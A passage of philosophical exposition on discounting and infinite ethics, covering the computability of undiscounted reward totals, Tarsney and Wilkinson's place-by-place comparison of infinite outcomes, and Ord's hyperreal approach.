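When we do have such a guarantee, we may not need the discount. With rewards of at most 1 in size and a 1% hazard per step, discounting with $\gamma = 0.999999$ changes the expected total by less than 0.01. Stopping the undiscounted sum at the cut-off of 917 steps given earlier is just as accurate.

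A defender could instead say that an uncomputable total was never the right ideal. This position is consistent, but it makes what matters depend on what programs can compute, and it still doesn't determine a discount factor.

### What an infinite future does to impartial ethics

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) examine what happens if we don't discount. They consider views that add up value, give every person or place equal weight, and rank risky actions by their expected totals. If the universe already contains infinite value, no finite improvement changes its total. Even a small probability of an infinite future makes the expected total of every action infinite or undefined. Taken literally, these views imply that nothing we can do is better than anything else.

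Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that we can avoid much of this paralysis by comparing outcomes place by place. Suppose one outcome has values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, ... and another has 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., with the two identical from the fourth place on. The differences are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ..., which add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept such a comparison only if the sum of the differences doesn't depend on the order in which we add them.

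An agent can compare risky actions by looking at the probability of each possible value at each place. This lets it ignore effects that it can't predict. For example, some cosmological theories imply that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious beings forever, long after ordinary life has ended. Our actions might change which of these beings exist, but we have no evidence that any action makes a particular one more likely, so the probabilities are the same for every action and cancel out. If only finitely many places remain after this canceling, the agent can compare the expected effects of its actions there without discounting.

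This doesn't always work, because our descendants might be able to create infinitely many lives, and our actions might affect the probability that they do. If every such life would be good, raising that probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is an infinite improvement, which outweighs any finite benefit today. But if the lives have values 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., the sum of the differences depends on the order, and the method doesn't rank the actions. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the actions may then be incomparable.

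They also describe conflicts between principles that agree in finite cases. For example, it can't always be better to raise the expected value at every place and also always be better to replace every possible outcome with a better one. If such conflicts or widespread incomparability led us to give up these views, they suggest four alternatives:

- discounting later welfare;
- giving up impartial value, or denying that it should guide our choices;
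- counting only those who will exist whatever we choose;
- ignoring very small probabilities.

They think each alternative has worse drawbacks than extending the original view to infinite cases, though they grant that the difficulties count somewhat in the alternatives' favour. Discounting by time also leaves a problem unsolved. If space is infinite, infinitely many people may be alive at a single moment, so we might have to discount by distance as well. Few people would accept that someone matters less because they live further away, but the argument from convergence supports both kinds of discounting equally well.

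### Whether a definite total is enough

Ord objects to discounting as a way of avoiding infinities because it also changes how we rank finite alternatives, such as 1 now and 100 at step 500. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, he calls such workarounds premature. If hyperreal numbers can give endless futures definite totals, we can compare those futures without discounting.

This answers the complaint that undiscounted totals don't exist, at least for streams whose hyperreal total doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, but not the complaint that no program can find the totals. The earlier stream gives 0 until some program $P$ halts and 1 at every step from then on. Its hyperreal total is $\omega - t$ if $P$ halts at step $t$ and 0 if $P$ never halts, but no program can determine in every case whether the total is zero or infinite.

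Even a finite total can be uncomputable, as $K$ shows, so a richer number system can't remove the difficulty. To compare endless futures in practice, an agent needs to know something about them, such as a formula for the rewards, a repeating pattern, or a step after which its actions make no difference.
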